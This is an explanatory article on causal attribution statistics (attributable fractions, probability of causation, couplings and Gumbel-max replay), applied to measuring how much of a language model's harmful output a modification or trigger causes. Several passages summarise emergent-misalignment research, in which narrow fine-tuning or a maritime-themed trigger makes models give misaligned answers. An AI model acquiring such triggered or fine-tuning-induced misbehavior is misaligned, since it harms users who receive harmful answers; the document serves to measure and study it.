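# How much of a model's harmful behavior is due to a given cause when it also occurs without that cause

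## What it means to say a behavior is due to a cause

Causal attribution means working out how much of an outcome comes from one suspected cause when the outcome also occurs without it. Epidemiologists face this problem when they study lung cancer. Some people who have never smoked get the disease, so not every case in a smoker is due to smoking. Language models raise the same problem. A model may give harmful answers at some low rate even when nobody has tampered with it. If the rate goes up after someone retrains it, some of the harmful answers are new and the rest would have occurred anyway.

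In an invented example, testers run the same 1,000 prompts (the texts a model responds to) on a model and on a modified version of it. The original gives 20 harmful answers and the modified version gives 60. The *baseline rate*, p0, is how often the behavior occurs without the suspected cause, here 2%. The *exposed rate*, p1, is how often it occurs with the cause, here 6%. The word "exposed" comes from medicine, where the suspected cause is typically something like radiation or asbestos.

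The *risk difference*, p1 − p0, is 4 percentage points: the modification adds four harmful answers per hundred prompts. Anyone who wants to know how much extra harm will reach users needs this figure. The *risk ratio*, p1 divided by p0, is 3, meaning that harmful answers are three times as frequent as before. The *attributable fraction* is the excess as a share of all the harmful answers the modified model gives:

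$$AF = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{6 - 2}{6} \approx 67\%$$

Of the 60 harmful answers, the original model would have produced about 20 anyway. The other 40 or so, about two thirds of the total, are extra. This fraction equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, so it depends only on that ratio and not on the absolute level of harmful answers.

| Baseline rate | Exposed rate | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
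|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 | 67% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | 3 | 67% |
| 30% | 34% | 4 points | 1.13 | 12% |
| 0% | 4% | 4 points | undefined | 100% |

The fraction can therefore be large even when the behavior is very rare, and small even when the cause adds a lot of harm. The 100% in the bottom row requires a baseline of exactly zero, which a test that found no harmful answers does not establish. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.57%. If the exposed rate is 1%, a baseline of 0.57% would lower the fraction from 100% to 43%.

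If the modification makes harmful answers rarer, the fraction is negative. In such cases, epidemiologists treat the absence of the exposure as the exposure and call the result a preventable fraction.

### The counterfactual baseline

The subtraction makes sense only if the 2% represents how often the modified model would have answered these prompts harmfully if nobody had modified it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. For exposed people, Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, start with the number of cases observed, subtract the number that would have occurred in the same people without the effect of the exposure, and divide the result by the number observed. In the example, this is (60 − 20)/60.

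In medicine, researchers cannot observe how often smokers would have become ill if they had not smoked. They estimate that rate from nonsmokers and have to assume that the two groups are similar enough. Language models are easier to study because an experimenter can copy a model, modify one copy, and give both the same prompts. The comparison shows how much the modification changed the rate of harmful answers, but it does not show which harmful answers the modification caused. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time.

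Testers can also remove the cause in more than one way. Suppose the modification in the example was *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and that the dataset consisted of bad medical advice. If the testers use the untouched model as the baseline, they measure the effect of the whole procedure. If they instead use a second copy fine-tuned on good medical advice, they measure how much harm came from the advice being bad, beyond any effect of fine-tuning on medical text. If this second copy gives harmful answers 4% of the time, the attributable fraction is 33% with that baseline and 67% with the untouched model, and both figures are correct.

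Suppose also that all 1,000 prompts mentioned the sea. The testers could reword them to leave the sea out and give them to the same fine-tuned model. If it answers 5% of the reworded prompts harmfully, the mention of the sea accounts for 17% of the harmful answers to the original prompts. In this comparison, the mention of the sea is a *trigger*, a feature of the input that raises the rate of a behavior in a particular model, and the fine-tuning is part of the background. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar comparison using two OpenAI models fine-tuned on data that included recipes for poisonous fish. The models gave more misaligned answers when ordinary questions were reworded to have a maritime theme.

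A suspected cause may also be in the *system prompt*, the text that a company or developer puts before the user's message to set the model's role and rules. Here too, "without" is ambiguous, because a tester can either delete the system prompt or replace it with a different one.

Much of the research on these comparisons concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define it relative to a baseline, as an increase in bad behavior that fine-tuning causes. Both the prompts and the bad content must fall outside the subject of the training data, and a loss of competence does not count. They measure the increase from the model before fine-tuning. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also train a *matched control*,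 a model treated like the exposed one in every respect except the suspected cause. The control is trained on the same prompts, with good answers instead of bad ones.

A model can give misaligned answers even after harmless training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent responses were misaligned. An attributable fraction is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without a description of its baseline.

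### The share of all cases

The attributable fraction covers only what the modified model produces. A company that runs both the original and modified versions may want to know what share of their combined harmful answers would disappear if it withdrew the modified one. This share is the *population attributable fraction*. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) defines it as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases in the whole population and E is the number expected if nobody had been exposed. The paper gives an example from the epidemiologist Richard Doll, whose figures for England and Wales were 11,189 lung cancer deaths and 1,875 expected without smoking, which makes the fraction 83%.

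When only the rates are known, the usual shortcut is a formula that Morton Levin published in 1953, also in work on lung cancer. With π for the share of the population that is exposed,

$$PAF = \frac{\pi(RR - 1)}{1 + \pi(RR - 1)}$$

If the company sends 10% of its traffic to the modified model and the risk ratio is 3, the result is 0.2/1.2, or 17%. Out of 1,000 answers, the modified model gives 100, of which 6 are harmful, and the original gives 900, of which 18 are harmful. Without the modification, there would have been 20 harmful answers instead of 24, and the 4 extra are 17% of the 24. The result rises to 50% if the modified model gets half the traffic, and to 67%, which equals the attributable fraction, if it gets all of it. A rarely used model can therefore have a high attributable fraction and still add little to the total number of harmful answers.

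Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%, because an answer that needed two causes counts under both. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts that contain a trigger, and removing either the fine-tuning or the trigger lowers the rate to 2%. Each cause then has an attributable fraction of 67%, for a total of 133%. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that the fractions for different causes of a disease, calculated separately, usually add up to more than 100%. She also shows that a high fraction may mean little. If being over 15 is treated as a risk factor for breast cancer, its population attributable fraction is 100%. In the same way, 100% of a language model's harmful behavior could be attributed to its having been trained at all.

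### What to count

All of these figures are ratios of counts, and the thing counted can be a response, a prompt or a training run. Testers often draw several responses to each prompt. They may then count either the harmful responses or the prompts that drew at least one, and this choice can change the attributable fraction a great deal. Suppose 30% of responses are harmful at baseline and 60% are harmful with exposure, so the attributable fraction is 50%. If testers draw five independent responses per prompt and count a prompt as harmful when at least one response is, the rates become 83% and 99%, and the fraction falls to 16%.

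Published reports do not always give enough information to convert a rate per prompt into a rate per response. Kaur discusses the document that Anthropic released with Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts were flagged. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

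The choice of unit also affects how much evidence there is. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so fifty responses to one prompt carry less information than fifty responses to different prompts. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives a rough effective sample size, where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation among them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, drew 400 responses from each fine-tuned model, fifty to each of eight questions. If the correlation were only 0.1, the design effect would be 5.9, and the 400 responses would carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit of inference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such clustering could more than triple the standard error on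 two widely used tests.

Adding prompts does not help with the third unit. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so the same recipe gives different models with different seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure and secure code, using two seeds for nearly every base model. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure version was slightly worse than the secure one with one seed and slightly better with the other. A tester with 10,000 responses from a single run knows that model well but has only one sample of the dataset's general effect.

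### The share of responses and the single response

If a model's attributable fraction is 67%, the two rates behind that figure do not establish that any given harmful answer from the modified model has a 67% chance of having been caused by the modification. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the distinction in its title with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women blamed Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor for their diabetes. Good data on groups can show whether the drug can cause diabetes and how much it raises the risk, which are questions about effects of causes. Whether it caused a particular woman's diabetes is a question about causes of effects. Dawid and Musio remark that both events in her case are already known, since she took the drug and fell ill, and that the only uncertainty is whether the first caused the second.

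The 40 extra harmful answers in the example are a net figure. The modification could have caused 40 new ones, or caused 50 and prevented 10. It may also have shaped the content of some harmful answers in cases where the original model would have given a different harmful answer anyway. Greenland and Robins similarly distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from the wider class of cases in which the exposure played some part. Only the excess can be estimated from rates without strong further assumptions. The *probability of causation* is the chance that one harmful response would not have occurred without the cause. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes confusing this probability with an attributable fraction as a common fallacy.

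### Conditions for a causal reading

The formulas do not guarantee that the excess comes from the cause. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* notes that people who visit doctors have more heart disease than people who do not, and that careless use of the formula would attribute the difference to the visits.

The groups therefore have to be comparable, meaning that they would have shown the same rate without the cause. A difference between them that also affects the outcome is called *confounding*. Suppose the original model answers 10% of risky prompts and 1% of ordinary prompts harmfully, and the modified model triples both rates. The company sends the modified model 1,000 prompts, half of them risky, and the original 9,000, a tenth of them risky. The logs show 165 harmful answers from the modified model (16.5%) and 171 from the original (1.9%), for an apparent attributable fraction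 of 88%. But the original would have answered 5.5% of the modified model's prompts harmfully. That is the right baseline, and it gives a true fraction of 67%.

Levin's formula fails here as well. The true population fraction is 33%, but the formula gives 43% with the ratio from the logs and 17% with the correct ratio of 3. Mansournia and Altman recommend a different version when the risk ratio is adjusted for confounding. It multiplies the attributable fraction by the exposed share of cases instead of using the exposed share of the population. The modified model produced 165 of the 336 harmful answers, or 49%, and multiplying that by the attributable fraction of 67% gives 33%. Testers who give both models identical prompts avoid this confounding, which is the main advantage of an experiment over usage logs.

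Harm also has to be measured the same way in both groups. Researchers usually use a *judge*, a language model that scores whether a response is harmful, typically from 0 to 100, and count responses below a cutoff such as 30 as misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judges and different treatment of scores exactly at the cutoff, the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Taking the baseline rate from the lowest of these settings and the exposed rate from the highest would give an attributable fraction of 71% for a cause that had no effect. Combining figures from two different papers carries the same risk.

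Finally, we have to specify what removing the cause means. Levine makes this point about estimates of the deaths attributable to obesity. Diet and exercise, liposuction and gene therapy would all reduce obesity but would affect mortality differently, so the number of "deaths without obesity" depends on how obesity is reduced. Likewise, developers could train a model "without the insecure code" by deleting the code, replacing it with secure code, or skipping that stage of training. Some epidemiologists object to this requirement. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends pluralism about causes, argues that the requirement would stop researchers from treating states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully.

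The objection is weaker for language models, where experimenters can usually name the intervention and carry it out, sometimes on an internal state. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity associated with speaking as a reckless person, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned responses fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. That would be an attributable fraction of 100%. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so the figure applies to removing both the directions and that learning.

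## From a share of cases to the probability that one response was caused

In the example, the modified model gave 60 harmful answers and the original gave 20 on the same prompts. Suppose a user complains about one of the 60. To find out whether the modification caused it, an investigator would have to know how the original model would have answered that user on that occasion, which nobody observed. The two rates still limit the range of possible values for the probability that the modification caused the answer, sometimes enough to be useful.

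### Necessity and sufficiency

Statisticians describe the problem with *potential outcomes*. Each case has two of them: Y₁, the outcome with the suspected cause, and Y₀, the outcome without it. Here 1 stands for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. An investigator can observe only one of the two in any given case, depending on whether the cause was present (X = 1) or absent (X = 0). In this notation, the probability of causation, or the chance that a harmful response needed the cause, is

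$$PC = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid X = 1,\ Y_1 = 1)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined this quantity in 1999 as the *probability of necessity*. He also defined the *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that the cause would produce the behavior in a case where both are absent:

$$PS = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid X = 0,\ Y_0 = 0)$$

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe different uses for the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency. Lawsuits are about necessity, because the harm has already happened. A policymaker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people needs the probability of sufficiency.

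The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency can differ widely. Suppose the modification never prevents a harmful answer. It then accounts for 40 of the modified model's 60 harmful answers, so the probability that one of these answers would have been harmless without the modification (the probability of necessity) is 67%. The original model answered 980 prompts harmlessly, and the modification turned only 40 of those answers harmful, so the probability of sufficiency is 4%.

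### The range that two rates allow

Every case belongs to one of four groups: harmful only with the cause, harmful either way, harmful only without the cause, and harmless either way. Let b be the share of cases that are harmful only with the cause, and c the share that are harmful only without it. The exposed rate p1 consists of b plus the cases that are harmful either way. The baseline rate p0 consists of c plus those same cases. Subtracting one from the other gives p1 − p0 = b − c, or

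$$b = p_1 - p_0 + c$$

Since c cannot be negative, b is at least p1 − p0. It cannot exceed p1, because all the cases in b are harmful with the cause, or 1 − p0, because all of them are harmless without it. The probability of causation is b as a share of all exposed harmful cases, b/p1, so

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PC \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

The derivation assumes no confounding. Tian and Pearl showed that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

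Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, work through the case of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. In a large imagined trial on people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. Did the aspirin cure Ann? The bounds put the probability between 60% and 100%. Two different populations of 100 people, both of which fit the trial exactly, produce these extremes:

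| Recover only with aspirin | Recover either way | Recover only without aspirin | Recover neither way | Probability that aspirin cured Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 0 | 70 | 60% |
| 30 | 0 | 12 | 58 | 100% |

A bigger trial would not help to choose between the rows. Nobody can both take and not take aspirin for the same headache, so no trial reveals how the two potential outcomes are paired.

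The upper bound is below 100% only if p0 and p1 add up to more than 100%, so it doesn't help with rare behaviors. In the running example, with rates of 2% and 6%, the probability of causation is between 67% and 100%. If both rates had been 2%, the range would have been 0% to 100%, because the modified model might have given harmful answers to the same 20 prompts as the original or to 20 different ones. A court that asks whether causation is more likely than not could therefore use low rates to support a claim that the cause was responsible, but never to rule it out. With common behaviors, it could do either. If 90% of responses are harmful with the cause and 60% without it, the probability of causation is between 33% and 44%, so causation is less likely than not.

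### Monotonicity

Monotonicity, the assumption that the cause never prevents the behavior, makes c zero. The probability of causation then equals the attributable fraction, (p1 − p0)/p1. Without monotonicity, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on that probability. Tian and Pearl object to the name "attributable fraction" because the formula is a purely statistical ratio, which measures attribution only if there is no confounding and monotonicity holds. They complain that the literature rarely states these assumptions.

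Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If the behavior is rarer with the cause than without it, overall or in any subgroup, the cause must have prevented some cases. Even if the behavior is more common with the cause in every subgroup, the cause may have prevented some cases while producing a larger number. Tian and Pearl add a test that combines an experiment with records of ordinary use. Under monotonicity, the rate of harmful behavior in ordinary use must lie between the rates expected if nobody were exposed and if everybody were. Passing this test does not establish monotonicity either, which Dawid and colleagues call "a strong, perhaps overstrong, assumption".

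Monotonicity is a doubtful assumption for language models. A model fine-tuned on insecure code might answer a request for advice with irrelevant code when the original model would have given harmful advice. One such case violates monotonicity, but a few would barely change the result. If the modification prevented 2 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, it must have caused 42 of the 60 instead of 40, and the probability of causation would be 70% instead of 67%.

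### Combining an experiment with usage logs

When the cases are not comparable, experimental rates and usage logs can still be combined to give a lower bound on the probability that a harmful response was caused by the exposure. Tian and Pearl take the share of all cases that are harmful in ordinary use, subtract the share that would be harmful if nobody were exposed, and divide by the share that are both exposed and harmful. In the earlier example of confounded traffic, the company's logs contained 336 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, 165 of them from the modified model. The original model would have given 226 harmful answers if it had handled all 10,000 prompts. The bound is (336 − 226)/165, or 67%, whereas a naive comparison of the rates in the logs gave 88%.

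Combining experimental and observational data can reveal more than either does alone. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2018) gives the example of an imaginary drug that raises the death rate from 12% to 30% in an experiment. Outside the experiment, half the population takes the drug, and 18% of the takers die compared with 24% of the others. The drug caused every death among the takers, even though they died less often than the others. If nobody had taken it, 12% of the population would have died, and the non-takers who died already make up that 12%. So none of the takers would have died without the drug.

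### Using the prompt to narrow the range

A *covariate* is a characteristic of a case, fixed before the exposure, that may affect the outcome. If investigators know its value for the case in question, they can calculate the bounds from cases with the same value. Dawid and colleagues show that a covariate can help even if investigators know its value only for the cases in the data. They calculate the difference in rates for each value of the covariate, replace negative differences with zero, average the results and divide by p1. The resulting lower bound is always at least as high as the one calculated without the covariate.

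For a language model, the natural covariate is the prompt, which investigators usually have. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts in the running example ask for advice and half ask for stories. The modification raises the harmful rate from 1% to 10% on requests for advice and lowers it from 3% to 2% on requests for stories. The overall rates are still 2% and 6%, but the probability of causation for a randomly chosen harmful answer is now at least 75%, because the modification must have caused at least 45 of the 60 harmful answers. The lower bound is 90% for a harmful piece of advice and zero for a harmful story.

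The probability that a treatment caused a given outcome can differ greatly from the attributable fraction. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, construct an example with two equally large groups. The treatment raises the rate of a bad outcome from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other. Overall the rate falls from 45% to 25%, which makes the attributable fraction −0.8. Yet the treatment caused at least 60% of the bad outcomes that occurred under it, so it probably caused any given one of them.

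A covariate can also lower the upper bound, but for rare behaviors the bound usually stays at 100%. A *mediator*, a variable through which the cause acts, may lower it further. Dawid and colleagues give an example with the same rates of 12% and 30%, in which the whole effect passes through a mediator. The exposure raises the mediator's frequency from 2.5% to 25%, and the outcome occurs in 90% of cases with the mediator and 10% without it. The exposure can switch the mediator on in at most 25% of cases, and this can cause the outcome in at most 90% of those, or 22.5% of all cases. Cases in which the exposure causes the outcome by switching the mediator off can add at most 0.25 percentage points, for a total of 22.75%. Since the outcome occurs in 30% of exposed cases, the exposure caused at most 76% of those outcomes, while the lower bound stays at 60%. The calculation assumes that the mediator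 carries the entire effect, which would be hard to establish for something measured inside a language model.

### Confidence intervals for a quantity that is only bounded

In practice, testers have to estimate these rates. The lower bound that uses covariates is especially sensitive to noise because it replaces negative differences with zero, so overestimates and underestimates don't fully cancel and the bound tends to come out too high. Suppose testers compare two identical copies of a model that answers every prompt harmfully half the time, and they draw one response per prompt from each copy. On about a quarter of the prompts, only the first copy's response will be harmful. If the testers treat these single responses as the true rates for each prompt, they will get a lower bound of 25%/50%, or 50%, and an upper bound that is also 50%, although the true range is 0% to 100%.

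Zhang and colleagues address this by assuming that few values of the covariate have effects close to zero, and they warn that their intervals become unreliable when this assumption is badly wrong. In that case they suggest using coarser groups, which widens the bounds. A tester might therefore sort prompts into a few subjects instead of estimating a rate for each prompt from a handful of responses.

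They also compare three ways of calculating a 95% confidence interval. The usual method assumes monotonicity and puts an interval around the attributable fraction. Another covers the whole range of possible values by extending each end outward by 1.96 standard errors. The method they recommend aims to cover only the true probability, a single number in that range. If the range is wide, the true value cannot be close to both ends, so the interval is likely to miss it at only one end, and extending each end by 1.64 standard errors is enough.

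In simulations where monotonicity was false, the interval that assumed it almost never contained the true value. Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 observations halved that interval's width but did not correct its location. The recommended interval contained the true value at least 95% of the time. With 2,000 observations, it was more than twice as wide as the interval that assumed monotonicity (0.30 compared with 0.13).

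Zhang and colleagues then applied the methods to a trial in which patients gargled with either licorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat from a breathing tube. For patients who had used sugar water and had a sore throat 90 minutes after reaching the recovery unit, the estimated probability that licorice would have prevented it was between 73% and 100%, with a confidence interval of 58% to 100%. For sore throats at 30 minutes, the estimated range was 50% to 100%, with a confidence interval of 30% to 100%. Both ranges reach 100% because sore throats were uncommon in both groups.

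### Excess cases and cases in which the cause played a part

In Greenland and Robins's terms, the probability of causation includes only excess cases and leaves out those in which the exposure merely played a part. A smoker may get lung cancer at 60 that would have developed at 75 without smoking. This case is not an excess case in a count of everyone who gets lung cancer by age 80, even though smoking contributed to it.

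The same thing can happen in a conversation with a model. Suppose the original model gives harmful advice in 40 of 100 ten-message conversations, always near the end. The modified model gives it in the same 40 and in 10 others, always in its second message. If a conversation counts as harmful when it contains any harmful advice, the modification caused 10 of the 50 harmful conversations, and the probability of causation is 20%. But the modification also made the harmful advice come earlier in the other 40, so it contributed to the harm in all 50.

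Investigators can capture some of this by defining the outcome more narrowly. If the outcome is harmful advice within the first three messages, all 50 become excess cases. Dawid and Musio make the same point about death. Everyone eventually dies with or without a drug, so the drug can only have caused death within some period. A narrower definition does not help when two causes were each enough to produce the response at the same moment. The response would still have occurred if only one of them had been removed, so the probability of causation is zero for both.

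### When the response is a random draw

The randomness in a model's choice of words makes it less clear what "would have happened" means. Suppose that on one prompt the modified model answers harmfully 50% of the time and the original 25% of the time, and the modified model has just given a harmful answer. The prompt is fully known, but the bounds still allow any probability of causation from 50% to 100%.

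Getting a single figure requires an assumption about how the two models' random draws are related, which statisticians call a *coupling*. One option is to use the same random number between 0 and 1 for both models. The modified model answers harmfully if the number is below 0.5, and the original does so if it is below 0.25. Since the modified model answered harmfully, the number was below 0.5, and there is a 50% chance that it was also below 0.25. The probability of causation is therefore 50%. If the original model instead makes an independent draw, it would have answered harmlessly 75% of the time, so the probability is 75%. The models could also share a number but use it in opposite directions, so that the original answers harmfully if the number is above 0.75. The two models would then never both answer harmfully, and the probability would be 100%.

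| Coupling | Only modified harmful | Both harmful | Only original harmful | Both harmless | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared number, same direction | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent draws | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Shared number, opposite directions | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Each model's own rate is the same in every row. *TACC* (2026), which studies the choice of coupling in causal models, notes that infinitely many joint distributions fit the same pair of rates. It also notes that when there are only two possible outcomes, using the shared number for both models is the only coupling that satisfies monotonicity.

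Under independent draws, the probability of causation for a single prompt is always 1 − p0, whatever the exposed rate is. If the "modified" model were an exact copy of the original, with a harmful rate of 25%, a harmful answer would have a 75% chance of counting as an effect of a modification that changed nothing, because a new draw can change the answer by itself. A shared random number gives zero, which is the sensible answer for a change without any effect. Independent draws may seem more realistic, since the software would probably have used different random numbers if the company had sent this prompt to the original model, but they count luck as an effect of the modification. Testers got a false 50% from single responses by identical copies for the same reason, because they treated independent luck as a difference between the models.

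A shared draw is therefore better for judging what the modification did, though it is not a fact about the world. Dawid and Musio discuss models in which the noise is separate in the actual and imagined worlds, and others in which all background conditions stay the same. They conclude that what to hold fixed is "a matter of imagination rather than science" and depends on the purpose of the question. Tian and Pearl cite a 1989 paper by Robins and Greenland for the point that, even without confounding, the probability of causation depends on the process that generates the data.

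### Replaying a response with the same random numbers

With a language model, an investigator can hold the randomness fixed. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and separate software, called the sampler, picks one. In the *Gumbel-max* method, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it.

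This separates the model's effect from that of random sampling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses the method to produce altered versions of student essays, describes recording the random numbers, changing the input, and picking the tokens again with the same numbers. An investigator can instead keep the input and swap the model. If the original model gives a harmless response with the recorded numbers, the modification made the difference under this coupling.

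In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save memory by storing the state of the random-number generator at each step instead of a number for every token in the vocabulary. Reusing the seed is enough when both models start from the same prompt. It can fail when the replay begins partway through a response, because the generator is then at a different point in its sequence.

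Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) showed in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that an investigator who has not stored the random numbers can infer possible values from the response. The observed token must have had the highest total at its step, so their algorithm draws random numbers consistent with this at each step and runs the changed model with them. Many different sets of numbers could have produced the same response, so repeating the procedure gives a probability. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, a small model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, and generated what the edited model would have written with random numbers inferred from each sentence. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome. This is in effect a probability of sufficiency, since both the edit and the outcome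 were absent when the original sentences were generated.

The Gumbel-max method has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). A replay can replace one token with another only if the new token has become more probable relative to the old one. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a sampler picked token A when the probabilities were 60% for A and 40% for B. If A's probability rises to 70%, the replay must pick A again. With only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If the model's whole answer were a single yes or no, a replay on the prompt with rates of 50% and 25% would therefore give a probability of causation of 50%.

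With three possible answers, the probability of causation depends on the sampler. Suppose the modified model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, a refusal 25% and an evasive answer 25%, while the original gives a harmful answer 25% of the time and otherwise refuses. Another standard sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where a random number falls. If the harmful answer comes first on the line, the probability of causation is 50%. If the order is refusal, harmful answer, evasion, the harmful answer occupies 0.25 to 0.75 for the modified model and 0.75 to 1 for the original. These ranges don't overlap, so the probability of causation is 100%.

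Gumbel-max does not depend on the order. It uses the ratio of each other answer's probability to that of the harmful answer, taken from whichever model has the larger ratio. These ratios are 3 for refusal and 0.5 for evasion. Both models give the harmful answer with probability 1/(1 + 3 + 0.5), or 22%, so the probability of causation is 1 − 22/50, or 56%. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) discusses another option, a *maximal coupling*, which makes the two outcomes agree as often as possible and would give a probability of causation of 50% here.

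Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel noise by citing a classic model of human choice, in which people add random noise to the value of each option and choose the option with the highest total. If a language model's sampler works like this, with more than two options and independent noise of the same kind for each, the noise has to be Gumbel. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this defense rests mainly on precedent and that other stable methods exist. Chatzi and colleagues report the objection that stability suits only some applications and can permit counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. If a company has kept its random numbers and knows its sampler, a replay establishes what that software would have produced. But the result can depend on the order in which the sampler lists its options, which should hardly affect whether a modification harmed someone.

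Long responses cause another difficulty, because one changed token alters the probabilities of all later ones and the two texts drift apart. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then renamed her Maeve and replayed the rest with the same random numbers. The opening stayed the same, but the ending changed from Lyra having lost everyone she loved to Maeve reuniting with her lost love. A replay can therefore make a harmful response harmless, or the reverse, even when every token choice satisfies stability. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, found essentially no correlation between the scores of very different models that shared their random numbers. For such models, a replay is effectively an independent draw, so the result on the example prompt would move from 50% toward 75%.

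The choice of coupling doesn't affect the attributable fraction, because it changes only how the responses are paired, not how often each model responds harmfully. Sharing random numbers does reduce the number of responses needed to estimate the difference between the two rates. On the example prompt, the variance of the difference is 0.44 with independent draws and 0.19 with a shared number, so testers would need 57% fewer responses for the same precision. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured reductions of up to 75% for sufficiently similar models.

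Investigators who do not want to commit to one coupling can limit the couplings they consider plausible. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, suggest assuming that the two potential outcomes are positively related, which is weaker than monotonicity. For harmful responses, this would mean that when one model responds harmfully in a case, the other is at least as likely to do so in that case as in other cases. The probability of causation then lies between the attributable fraction and 1 − p0. On the example prompt, this narrows the range from 50–100% to 50–75%. The range barely narrows for rare behaviors. With rates of 2% and 6%, the upper limit falls only from 100% to 98%.

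## Courts and the rule that a cause must double the risk

A civil court has to find for one side even when the evidence only narrows the probability of causation to between 67% and 100%. American judges have faced this problem since the early 1980s in injury claims over vaccines, drugs, chemicals and radiation. Many adopted the rule that when a plaintiff (the person who sues) relies only on a comparison between groups, the plaintiff must show that the exposure more than doubled the risk.

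*Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) defines *general causation* as whether the defendant's product could have caused the plaintiff's injury, and *specific causation* as whether it actually did. An experiment in which fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises the rate of harmful answers is evidence of general causation. A user harmed by one of those answers would still have to prove specific causation, which is where the doubling rule applies.

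### From "more likely than not" to a ratio of 2

In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers usually take to mean a probability above 50%. The attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, exceeds 50% when the risk ratio (RR) exceeds 2. If 10 in 1,000 unexposed people fall ill and 20 in 1,000 exposed people do, 10 of the 20 cases among exposed people are excess, which is exactly 50%. With one more case among exposed people, 11 of 21 are excess, or 52%.

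Without confounding, the attributable fraction is a lower bound on the probability of causation. A risk ratio above 2 therefore puts that probability above 50% for an exposed patient about whom the court knows nothing else. Some statisticians would refuse to apply a probability to an individual patient at all. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, describe a statistician who samples a box of balls and will say that 60% of them are blue. But the statistician won't say that a ball drawn from the box and hidden behind a screen has a 60% chance of being blue, because it either is or isn't. Judges have to decide individual cases, so they treat probability as a degree of belief.

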